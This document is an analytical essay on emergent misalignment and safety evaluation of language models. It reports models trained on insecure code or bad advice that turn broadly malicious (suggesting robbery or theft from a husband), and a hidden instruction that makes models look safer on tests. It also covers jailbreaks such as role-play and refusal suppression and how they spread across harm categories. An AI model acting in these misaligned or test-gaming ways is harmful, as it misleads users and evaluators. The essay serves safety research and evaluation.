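In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by training chatbots on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the trained models also gave toxic answers to general questions, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, so the flaws alone cannot explain the change. It seems to matter that the assistant gives flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it.

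Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it after training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. They tested each model on 44 prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

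Training on wrong advice caused a similar amount of misalignment whatever the subject, and training on correct advice caused none. A wrong answer to a maths problem is much less dangerous than wrong medical advice, so the misalignment does not seem to depend on how harmful the training examples are. About a quarter of the test prompts were about health, so the test partly measured the trained behaviour of the health model, but not of the maths or car models. Wang and colleagues also describe another team's work, in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

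Loss of refusal cannot explain these results. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before the model was trained on bad advice, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version had after the same training.

### Features for characters

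To look for a common cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity before and after the harmful training and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The most effective feature was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the trained models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training data, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Those characters would also behave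 badly in other ways, which would explain why training on one kind of harm changes behaviour on others.

On this account, the shared component represents a kind of speaker rather than a kind of harm. Different features still led to different faults. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while a feature for satire increased factual errors. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice to users.

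In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could return misaligned models almost to their original behaviour. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

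### Why format can matter more than subject

Emergent misalignment affects some prompts more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could predict which ones. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and used the model's activations before training to measure how far each prompt was from the average training prompt. After training, prompts closer to the training data received more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before training.

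These correlations probably overstate how well a single prompt's score can be predicted, because the researchers averaged the scores of neighbouring prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer where the relation was strongest. For the three sets of bad advice, the correlation may also arise because open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a malicious answer, tended to lie closer to the training data. The researchers found no such tendency for the insecure code, so this does not explain the correlation there.

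Li and colleagues also computed a misalignment direction for each trained model. Earlier work had reported cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between the directions from different training sets. Li and colleagues found that this depended on the format of the data:

| Training sets compared | Model | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | OLMo | 0.77 |
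| Bad medical advice and insecure code | OLMo | −0.04 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | OLMo | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The unpopular tastes include a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which harms nobody and which no harm taxonomy would group with medical misinformation. Yet training on these tastes produced a direction closer to the one from bad medical advice than training on the same medical advice in code form did. Changing the format also reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment spread easily from one subject to another when the task stayed the same, and much less when the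 task changed.

Removing the insecure-code direction from the OLMo model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment, whereas removing the model's own direction reduced it, so training may produce broad misalignment in several ways. Li and colleagues also argue against the persona account, because models they simply instructed to be evil showed no relation between malice and distance. This is good evidence that training does not switch the whole model to an evil character, but it counts less against a weaker version of the account, in which training strengthens a persona feature more for some prompts than for others.

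### Parameters behind the spread

Orgad and colleagues used their pruning method to test whether emergent misalignment depends on parameters shared across subjects. The subjects were bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each one, they found parameters that helped a misaligned model give the bad answers, deleted those parameters from the original model, and then trained it on the bad advice. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and outside the subject of the training data.

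The deletion greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three models. In most cases, it also worked when the parameters came from one subject and the training data from another. When a user complained about their husband, one Qwen model trained on bad medical advice suggested stealing from him. When the parameters were deleted before the same training, the model suggested couples therapy.

The pruned models still learned the bad advice. Another language model rated answers to 1,000 prompts from the training subject on how strongly each showed the trained fault, from 0 to 10. Untrained models scored at most 0.54, while trained models scored high, with little difference between pruned and unpruned ones. Pruning therefore affected how far the fault spread much more than whether the model learned it.

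Deleting the parameters for harmful generation reduced harmful answers across malware, hate and other categories, but it reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. Different kinds of harm therefore seem to share parts of at least two mechanisms, one for answering harmful requests and another that turns a narrow fault into general bad behaviour. This conclusion would be stronger if deleting the parameters for emergent misalignment did not reduce the ability to answer harmful requests.

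All three of Orgad and colleagues' training sets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues found that these sets occupy similar positions in activation space. The parameters shared between subjects might therefore be specific to bad advice. Repeating the experiment with insecure code would show whether they matter more widely.

### Unlearning refusal in one category

A model can also become less safe because it stops refusing. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained models not to refuse in one category and measured refusals in seven. They call any loss of refusal in the other categories emergent misalignment, although a model that answers more harmful requests need not have malicious aims. These are the percentages of prompts that Mistral-7B refused:

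| Category tested | Before | After unlearning in cybersecurity | After unlearning in "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 |

The cybersecurity training mostly affected the cybersecurity and safety categories, but the safety training affected nearly every category. After the safety training, the model refused cybersecurity requests less often than safety requests. The pattern was broadly similar in Qwen, but the researchers had to retrain the whole model for safety and only a small added part for cybersecurity, so the two results are hard to compare.

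The categories themselves probably explain part of the difference. The cybersecurity prompts came from a single benchmark, while the safety prompts came from four general ones and covered whatever GPT-3.5 labelled as "safety", so training on them should have mixed effects. Mushtaq and colleagues also found that, at an early layer of Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations of safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with all the other categories. These overlaps fit the way the effects of training spread between categories, but two interventions are too few to establish that overlap predicts spread.

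The spread was also partly avoidable. When the researchers added examples of refusal from the other categories, one version of Mistral refused 99% of cybersecurity prompts and 96% of bias prompts, but only 28% of safety prompts. A model can therefore learn to treat categories differently if it is trained to, even though training on one category affects behaviour on the others when the training data has no examples from them.

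### Safety training tested on other categories

Training on good examples in one area can also reduce misalignment caused by harmful examples in another. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. However, with longer training, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the misalignment from spreading beyond code without fully correcting the code itself.

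A stricter test is to train on one harm category and leave another out. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral-7B that followed almost any instruction. They trained it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples came from many harm categories, only from harassment, or only from illegal acts. They removed prompts about weapons from the harassment set and prompts about misinformation from the illegal set, so that they could test for effects on a category missing from the training data.

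The researchers repeated the training with four sets of ethical principles, including one based on duty and one based on consequences. Averaged over the four, these are the percentages of HarmBench requests that the models answered harmfully:

| Category tested | Before | Many categories | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98 | 10 | 39 | 9 |
| Cybercrime | 89 | 12 | 32 | 15 |
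| Harassment | 86 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Illegal acts | 93 | 7 | 16 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 91 | 9 | 27 | 20 |

Training on harassment reduced harmful answers about chemical and biological dangers from 98% to 39%, about two thirds of the reduction achieved by training on many categories. Training on illegal acts achieved about 86% of the possible reduction for misinformation. We would expect these proportions if harm had a large shared component and smaller specific ones, though they describe the model's behaviour and not its internals. After training on illegal acts, the rate of harmful answers to chemical and biological requests was 9%, but this result is less informative because the researchers did not exclude weapons from the training data in that case.

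The held-out categories may also be less distinct than they sound. Del Pinal and colleagues give an example from the chemical and biological category in which the user asks where to buy party drugs. A model trained to refuse insults might well be better or worse at refusing questions about nerve agents than at refusing this one.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined categories that were rare in the training data rather than absent. Training reduced harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5% in categories that each made up less than 5% of the data, and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the more common ones. Relative to the starting rates, safety training helped rare and common categories about equally, with reductions of about 75% and 73%. The paper emphasises the larger absolute reduction in the rare categories, but these started at a higher rate.

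Uneven safety scores in deployed models do not rule out such broad transfer. In *aiXamine* (2026), Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories of one test but below 70 in three others. The paper compares safety training to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples without learning to generalise. But we cannot tell from a finished model's scores which categories its developers trained on, and large gaps can remain even after considerable transfer, as they did after harassment training.

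### Training on a category compared with training on harm in general

If categories had much of their own machinery, training on physical harm should be the best protection against requests about physical harm. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, provide a fairly direct test. They trained three models on general safety, cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity, then tested every version on all four. The training method was preference optimisation on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. During testing, they used a standard jailbreak called refusal suppression and counted how often a model gave usable help with a harmful request. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three training runs:

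| Requests tested | No training | General | Cybercrime | Physical harm | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 37.3 | 7.1 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Cybercrime | 61.2 | 24.9 | 42.3 | 24.9 | 35.8 |
| Physical harm | 40.0 | 14.7 | 21.8 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| Toxicity | 13.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Training on toxicity (insults, manipulation and discrimination) and general training each protected against requests about physical harm about as well as training on physical harm did. The differences are smaller than two percentage points and are probably noise, since a single prompt out of the 75 in this test changes the result by 1.3 points.

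Cybercrime is an exception, because training on cybercrime gave the worst protection against cybercrime. Qwen2.5-14B helped with 37.3% of cybercrime requests before the training and 38.3% after it, while general training reduced the figure to 25.9%. Having fewer examples may be part of the reason, since Guan and colleagues had only 787 pairs for cybercrime and used 1,500 for each of the others. In a separate experiment on a smaller Qwen model, increasing the number of general pairs from 1,000 to 2,000 cut the jailbreak's success rate from 24.0% to 12.8%.

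Differences between the category labels used for training and testing may also have contributed. The training set included only examples from PKU-SafeRLHF labelled as both cybercrime and privacy violation, while the test requests came from HarmBench's category for cybercrime and intrusion. An attack that only shuts down a website would fit the test category, but probably not the training set.

Guan and colleagues also compared three kinds of steering. Two add a fixed direction to the activations, one found by a difference of means and the other by a probe. In Llama, these changed the success rate by at most 4.5 points in any test, and matching the direction to the category of harm had no clear benefit. The third, called Flow, trains a small network to move activations from those of unsafe answers toward those of safe ones. It worked better, but matching the category again made little difference.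 Llama helped with 28.0% of requests about physical harm after general Flow training and 28.4% after Flow training on physical harm.

### Whether training changes only refusal

All this transfer might come from a change in the model's general tendency to refuse. Safety training on harassment could strengthen that tendency, and unlearning refusals in cybersecurity could weaken it, without changing how the model recognises harm. In support of this explanation, Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its harmfulness signal.

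One of Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments also suggests that a model can refuse harmful requests without explicitly recognising them as harmful. They deleted the parameters that Qwen2.5-14B used to classify requests as harmful. The pruned model then answered "No" whenever it was asked whether a request was harmful, but it still refused 81% of the harmful requests, down from 100%. Because it also answered "No" for every harmless request, it may have lost the ability to answer "Yes" rather than the ability to recognise harm.

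The effects of safety training can be fragile. After Guan and colleagues trained their models on general safety, a role-play jailbreak succeeded 2.7% of the time on average. Further training on harmless instructions raised this to 43.6%. Some of the increase was not due to losing the safety training, since the same instructions also raised the success rate in models without it, from 41.1% to 73.5%.

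A model that simply refused more often would also refuse more harmless requests. The smallest Qwen model did so after general safety training, with its refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions rising from 47.6% to 69.2%. In Llama, that rate fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%, while the success rate of refusal suppression fell from 29.7% to zero. Llama must therefore have used some information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones with similar words.

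The model could have had that information before this training. If Llama already represented insults and weapons partly along a general harm direction, training it to refuse insults might connect that direction to refusal, and the model would then refuse requests about weapons too. The training would change what the model refuses without changing how it recognises harm. This explanation fits the repairs better than a habit that ignores harm, though the studies did not look for such a connection inside the models.

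Del Pinal and colleagues asked their models whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics. Of two models trained only on the same harassment requests, the one trained with answers based on consequences agreed that it should maximise the happiness of as many people as possible, while the one trained with answers based on duty did not. Learning to refuse harassment would not by itself produce this difference. But the models may have picked up the ethical vocabulary of their training answers, so the result does not show that they had become better at recognising harm. A more direct test would be to ask the models, before and after training on harassment, whether requests about weapons could cause harm.

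## What category-by-category evaluation misses and what it catches

A chatbot that passes on all twelve of AILuminate's hazards may look as if it has proved itself in twelve separate ways. The evidence that models handle different kinds of harm partly in common suggests an objection to this reading:

1. People treat the scores for different harm categories as separate evidence about a model.
2. Much of a model's handling of harm is common to all the categories.
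3. A full table of passes therefore makes the model look more thoroughly tested than it is.

The objection holds for tests that use the same few jailbreaks on every category, but it is a much weaker reason to stop reporting scores by category.

### How people use category scores

MLCommons's second test measures how well chatbots withstand jailbreaks. The paper that introduces it, *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to set a maximum acceptable loss of safety for each hazard before they release a system. Checking each hazard separately is a sensible way to find what needs repair, and it misleads only if someone counts twelve passes as twelve separate confirmations that the safeguards work.

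Long taxonomies make this mistake easier. Most of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts, for instance, add little to a comparison between models. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) chose prompts one at a time based on the model's earlier answers. They reproduced AIR-Bench's ranking of models with a correlation above 0.90, using up to 99.9% fewer answers. At the largest reduction, each model answers about six prompts, which can cover at most six of the benchmark's 314 risks.

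The method favours prompts on which models differ, so it passes over those that nearly every model handles safely. A company still needs those prompts to find out whether its new model is the first to fail one.

### How much of the handling is common

The experiments on model internals support the objection most strongly for refusal, since steering with almost any refusal direction makes a model refuse more requests of every kind. Pruning experiments also give the objection some support when it is applied to harmful generation. Recognition of harm seems to vary more between categories.

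Tests of behaviour support the same conclusion, with reservations. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues gave 61 model configurations harmful requests from 18 categories in ten languages. They used factor analysis to look for a few underlying scales that could explain the many results. The main scale explained 7.4 times as much of the variation as the next one. On another dataset the ratio was only 3.3, just above the minimum of 3 that they had set for treating safety as a single scale.

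Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. Their data cannot establish this, because thorough safety training probably covers many harms at once. They also tested only 16 models, most of them at several randomness settings, so many of the 61 configurations are near-copies of each other.

Other comparisons find less in common between safety tests. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), benchmarks of the same ability tend to rank models alike, but benchmarks of the same safety concept do not. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares tests for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. With seven systems, two of the tests seemed to rank them in roughly opposite orders (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 systems the correlation was 0.02. The paper does not infer a common safety factor.

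Companies also add filters to their chatbots to screen requests and answers, and a filter may cover only biology. The chatbot can then fail more often in some categories than in others, even if its model has one mechanism for all harm.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose testers apply each of many jailbreaks to one request from each of twelve categories. Model A has a single refusal mechanism for all harm. Each jailbreak has a 2% chance of defeating it, and when one does, the model gives a harmful answer in all twelve categories. Model B has a separate refusal mechanism for each category, and each jailbreak has an independent 2% chance of defeating each one. A third, mixed model has one shared mechanism and twelve smaller ones, with the chances set so that each category again fails 2% of the time.

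| | Model A | Model B | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in each category | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that a jailbreak works in at least one category | 2% | 21.5% | 12.4% |
| Chance that it works in all twelve | 2% | Practically zero | 1% |
| Average number of categories opened by a jailbreak that works | 12 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

For model B, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215

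In the mixed model, a jailbreak has a 1% chance of opening the common gate. If it doesn't, it has about a 1.01% chance of opening each of the smaller gates.

An ordinary benchmark table shows only the first row, where the models are identical, but they call for different responses. Someone who wants any harmful answer will get one sooner from model B, though the chance of getting help with a weapon is 2% with either model. A jailbreak that works on model A works across categories, so whoever finds it can share it with people who want different things, but model A's developer has only one safeguard to repair.

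The example also shows that perfect scores in every category can be misleading. If testers try 100 jailbreaks on model A, there is a 13% chance that none of them opens the gate (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). They would then record 1,200 safe answers and a perfect score in all twelve categories for a model that fails 2% of the time. The twelve scores would be no more evidence of safety than one, because each jailbreak on model A works either in every category or in none. With model B, the chance of 1,200 safe answers is about 3 in 100 billion.

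### What a clean result rules out

If a model gives no harmful answers to n independent prompts, the highest failure rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. A clean result on AILuminate's 1,000 official prompts for one hazard therefore leaves room for a failure rate of about 0.3%. Pooling all 12,000 prompts lowers the figure to 0.025%, but this is a limit on the average over the hazards. It applies to each hazard only if all twelve have the same rate. If eleven hazards had a rate of zero and the twelfth had a rate of 0.3%, the average would be 0.025% and a clean result would still occur 5% of the time.

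A model can handle different categories of harm in the same way and still give unsafe answers at different rates. Although one scale explained much of Zhang and colleagues' data, the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 2.2% for requests for personal information to 13.5% for child abuse. Some categories may have had harder prompts, but a benchmark's categories can also differ in difficulty.

Pooling also requires independent tests, and tests are less independent when a model handles the categories in the same way. If the 12,000 prompts consisted of 1,000 jailbreaks, each applied to twelve categories, a result with no failures for model A would put an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate, rather than 0.025%, because only the 1,000 jailbreaks count as separate trials. AILuminate's standard prompts don't reuse jailbreaks like this, so they should be closer to independent, although many may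 share a type of cover story.

Even a single category can have too few prompts to support the conclusions people draw from it. If the judges made no errors, a model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still meet AILuminate's 0.1% limit for the top grade about 20% of the time. The version of HarmBench that Stewart and colleagues analysed has only 25 prompts about harassment, so a model with an 11% failure rate on such prompts could still pass all of them.

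Detecting small differences between categories also requires large samples. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) used 80 prompts per category and found differences of about six percentage points within some models, which it acknowledges are too small for the test to resolve. It still recommends reporting each category separately, using the example of a model that scored 35.0% on one measure of failure for cybercrime and 28.9% for misinformation. At rates like these, testers would need roughly 450 prompts per category to distinguish a six-point difference from chance.

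### Changing the jailbreak instead of the topic

Goel and colleagues tested 39 chat models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model 1,200 of AILuminate's practice prompts, spread evenly over the twelve hazards, first in plain form and then rewritten with each of a set of known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks included role-play, misdirection and translation. These are the average percentages of answers that did not violate the standard:

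| Hazard | Plain prompts | With jailbreaks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9 | 63.2 | 25.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9 | 56.4 | 23.5 |
| Defamation | 81.8 | 58.5 | 23.3 |
| Nonviolent crimes | 82.3 | 60.0 | 22.3 |
| Intellectual property | 88.1 | 65.9 | 22.3 |
| Privacy | 85.2 | 63.8 | 21.3 |
| Specialised advice | 84.9 | 64.6 | 20.3 |
| Sex-related crimes | 81.9 | 61.9 | 20.0 |
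| Violent crimes | 75.2 | 55.9 | 19.3 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 77.3 | 59.2 | 18.2 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9 | 58.7 | 15.3 |
| Sexual content | 59.3 | 52.9 | 6.4 |
| All hazards | 79.9 | 60.1 | 19.8 |

The drop in safety scores under jailbreaks was within six points of the average for every hazard except sexual content. Many of the models had apparently written sexual content even without a jailbreak, so their scores for it had less room to fall. Scores fell most for hate, even though steering experiments had found an unusually strong harm signal specific to hate. If that signal works the same way in these models, it did little to protect them against jailbreaks.

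All this fits the idea that jailbreaks mostly defeat something common to all hazards, such as refusal, but does not establish it. Models A and B have equal failure rates in every category, and averages over 39 models and many jailbreaks cannot show whether the same jailbreak defeated the same model on both weapons and privacy.

Errors by the judge may also have made the hazards look more alike. A single language model judged the answers. On a labelled sample that Goel and colleagues had rewritten with the jailbreaks, it accepted 17.1% of violating answers and rejected 29.7% of acceptable ones. If s is the true share of acceptable answers, such a judge should report a share of

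0.703s + 0.171(1 − s) = 0.171 + 0.532s

A true difference of 10 points between two hazards would then appear as 5.3 points, and the reported average of 60.1% would correspond to a true share of about 81%. The judge must be more accurate on plain prompts, because it reported 79.9% on them, and with these error rates it could report at most 70.3%. So part of the average fall may come from the judge becoming less reliable rather than the models becoming less safe. The labelled sample may have been unusually hard, but MLCommons states that the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

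The two most effective jailbreaks lowered average scores a great deal, and the least effective one hardly changed them. All but one of the jailbreaks lowered at least one model's score by more than 30 points, and all but one raised at least one model's score. A judge that misread a particular jailbreak would probably do so for every model, so judge errors do not easily explain why the same jailbreak raised one model's score and lowered another's.

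A smaller test with images came closest to model A. Goel and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on five models that accept images. One jailbreak always worked against one model and never against another, whatever the hazard.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned good grades on AILuminate's standard test, but every model tested became less safe under jailbreaks. The jailbreak figures are MLCommons' own, so they do not independently confirm Goel and colleagues' results. They also come from anonymous models with downloadable parameters, so they do not show how much less safe the leading companies' closed models become under jailbreaks.

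The AI Index also reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks from Stanford. Scores on the individual benchmarks can differ much more. In scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected for six leading models, every result on four of the benchmarks was at least 0.92, while HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 prompts in five areas of harm, and 0.47 on HarmBench. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for at most 0.25 of this 0.51 gap. The rest must come from other prompts, including those that embed a harmful request in a longer context.

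The length of a conversation can matter as much. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, compared single-message attacks with attacks over several messages. The success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. A table of results for twelve hazards, with one message per test, would not show this difference for any hazard.

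### What categories catch

Even if every model were like model A, some failures would be far worse than others. If one usable answer about a nerve agent does as much damage as 10,000 insults, failing on 0.01% of requests about nerve agents is as bad as writing an insult every time a user asks for one. But the nerve agent failures would barely change an average over prompts, which would mostly reflect the insults.

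What a model reveals when its refusals fail also depends on what it knows. The biology part of WMDP, one of the benchmarks in Spagliardi and colleagues' study, asks multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons and counts correct answers as unsafe. A model could do well on every test of refusal and still have this knowledge, which would become dangerous once somebody found a jailbreak. A general measure of refusal therefore can't replace such a test, and a biology test reveals little about what the model knows about explosives.

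Companies can also protect one area without protecting the rest. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of leading models in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. Among the jailbreaks assembled with expert guidance, ten were universal in biology for xAI's Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Whether the improvement in biology came from training or a filter, an overall score would have hidden both that improvement and the lack of it elsewhere.

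The weak areas also stayed largely the same when the attackers changed. Across five areas and two models, the success rates of randomly assembled and expert-assembled jailbreaks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Some of this agreement comes from one model being weaker overall, but the correlation suggests that the differences between areas are more than noise.

Developers can also set different refusal thresholds for different topics, and only separate scores will show where each threshold is. Copyright needs its own tests because failures there probably depend mostly on memorisation. A company with a legal duty to report child sexual abuse material also has to know about failures in that category, whatever the average across categories is.

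Usage policies also forbid some uses that a signal for harm is unlikely to mark, such as having a chatbot grade algebra answers to train a competing model. A chatbot could recognise every kind of dangerous request and still often break these rules. Testers can only find this out with scenarios written for each rule. When a violation depends on facts that never appear in the conversation, they have to test the company's other controls.

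If a model handles different harm categories in much the same way, its category scores can even be more informative. To imitate a developer who makes a model look safer in a test than it is in use, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction to be as cautious as possible. In one version, the instruction applied only to requests from the harm category where the model was weakest. A model that passes hard prompts in one category but fails easy ones in others has an improbable pattern of results. A statistic for detecting such patterns caught 90% of these cases but also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. When the instruction applied to all prompts, it caught only 35% of cases, because the models then looked like ordinary cautious ones.

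### Counting failures by jailbreak

The simplest addition to a category table is a count of how many categories each jailbreak works in. If testers tried 500 jailbreaks, models A and B would both be expected to produce 10 failures per category and 120 in total. Model A's failures would come from about 10 jailbreaks that work in all 12 categories, while model B's would come from about 108 jailbreaks, nearly all of which work in only one or two. The count requires no extra prompts if the testers already try each jailbreak in every category.

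FAR.AI already publishes something close to this. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones on four leading models. They found none that were universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the other two models, they also counted the areas in which each universal jailbreak worked:

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert-guided jailbreaks |
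|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |

The random jailbreaks tended to work in a single area, as in model B. Many more of the expert-guided ones worked in three or more areas, which is closer to model A. How unified a model's failures look therefore depends on the strength of the attack. A strong enough jailbreak might defeat several separate mechanisms at once, so joint failures alone do not prove that a model has a single mechanism. They do show how many areas one successful jailbreak affects, which a company needs to know to limit the damage.

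A result for one area is easily mistaken for a result for all of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested, but the technical report gives $58 as the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area. The broader claim seems to be a mistake, since Timm and colleagues' expert-guided search found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5.

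All five of FAR.AI's areas concern weapons or hacking. It is less surprising for a model to fail in both chemistry and explosives than in chemistry, hate and privacy together, so the same count over AILuminate's twelve hazards would be better evidence of whether models treat harm as a single category. MLCommons could publish that count, because Goel and colleagues record every model's result on each prompt under each jailbreak.

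### Transfer tables between categories

A count of categories does not show which ones fail together. For that, testers could calculate, for every pair of categories i and j,

T(j | i) = jailbreaks that work in both i and j / jailbreaks that work in i

Every entry would be 100% in model A, while in model B every entry for two different categories would be about 2%, the ordinary failure rate. The table need not be symmetrical. Suppose 10 jailbreaks work for weapons, 40 work for hate, and 9 work for both. Then 90% of the weapons jailbreaks also work for hate, but only 22.5% of the hate jailbreaks also work for weapons. Weapons would seem to have an extra layer of protection, and a test on hate alone would make the model look less safe on weapons than it is.

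Testers would have to make a separate table for each model. If they combined a model that fails at everything with one that fails at nothing, every entry would be 100%, even if neither model had a common mechanism. At a failure rate of 2%, they would also need about 4,800 jailbreaks to get the 96 failures in one category needed to estimate an entry near 50% to within 10 points. They could reduce this number by choosing jailbreaks that often work.

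The pruning and safety-training experiments produced similar tables and are better evidence about mechanisms, but they require altering the model. Most outside evaluators cannot do that to a company's model, though they can usually send it the same jailbreak with twelve different requests.

### Harmless requests and uneven budgets

A chatbot that refused everything would pass every category of harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a developer can raise an overall safety score this way, and they recommend reporting distinct abilities separately. HELM Safety includes XSTest, which checks for excessive refusal using safe questions that sound alarming, but the test now hardly distinguishes the six leading models in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, which all scored between 0.95 and 0.99.

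Harmless requests would be more useful if they came from the same topics as the harmful ones. For each request to break into a server, testers could add one about securing it, and count a success only if the model refuses the first and answers the second. A model that refuses 98% of the harmful requests would look excellent on those alone, but if it also refuses 40% of the harmless ones, it would succeed on at most 60% of the pairs. Reporting these pairs by category would also show where models are too cautious about harmless requests, as pruned models were when they began to respond to ordinary questions about money with refusals or apologies.

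Testers could offset these additions by running fewer tests whose results they can predict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a model's score on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench from about ten well-chosen prompts, with 18% to 34% less error than from ten random ones. Testers could start with a short test like this, try a few prompts in every category, and then focus on the categories where the model's results differ from what its overall score predicts.

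With 12,000 prompts, for example, an evaluator could use 500 for each of eight closely related categories and 2,000 for each of the four least related. If no prompt produced a failure, the evaluator could put the failure rate below about 0.6% in each closely related category and 0.15% in each of the others. Copyright and sexual content would be natural candidates for more prompts, the latter because it departed furthest from the average under jailbreaks. But an evaluator should not cut the tests on nerve agents merely because they resemble those on explosives, since a failure rate of 0.6% could be tolerable for a category such as defamation and unacceptable for nerve agents.
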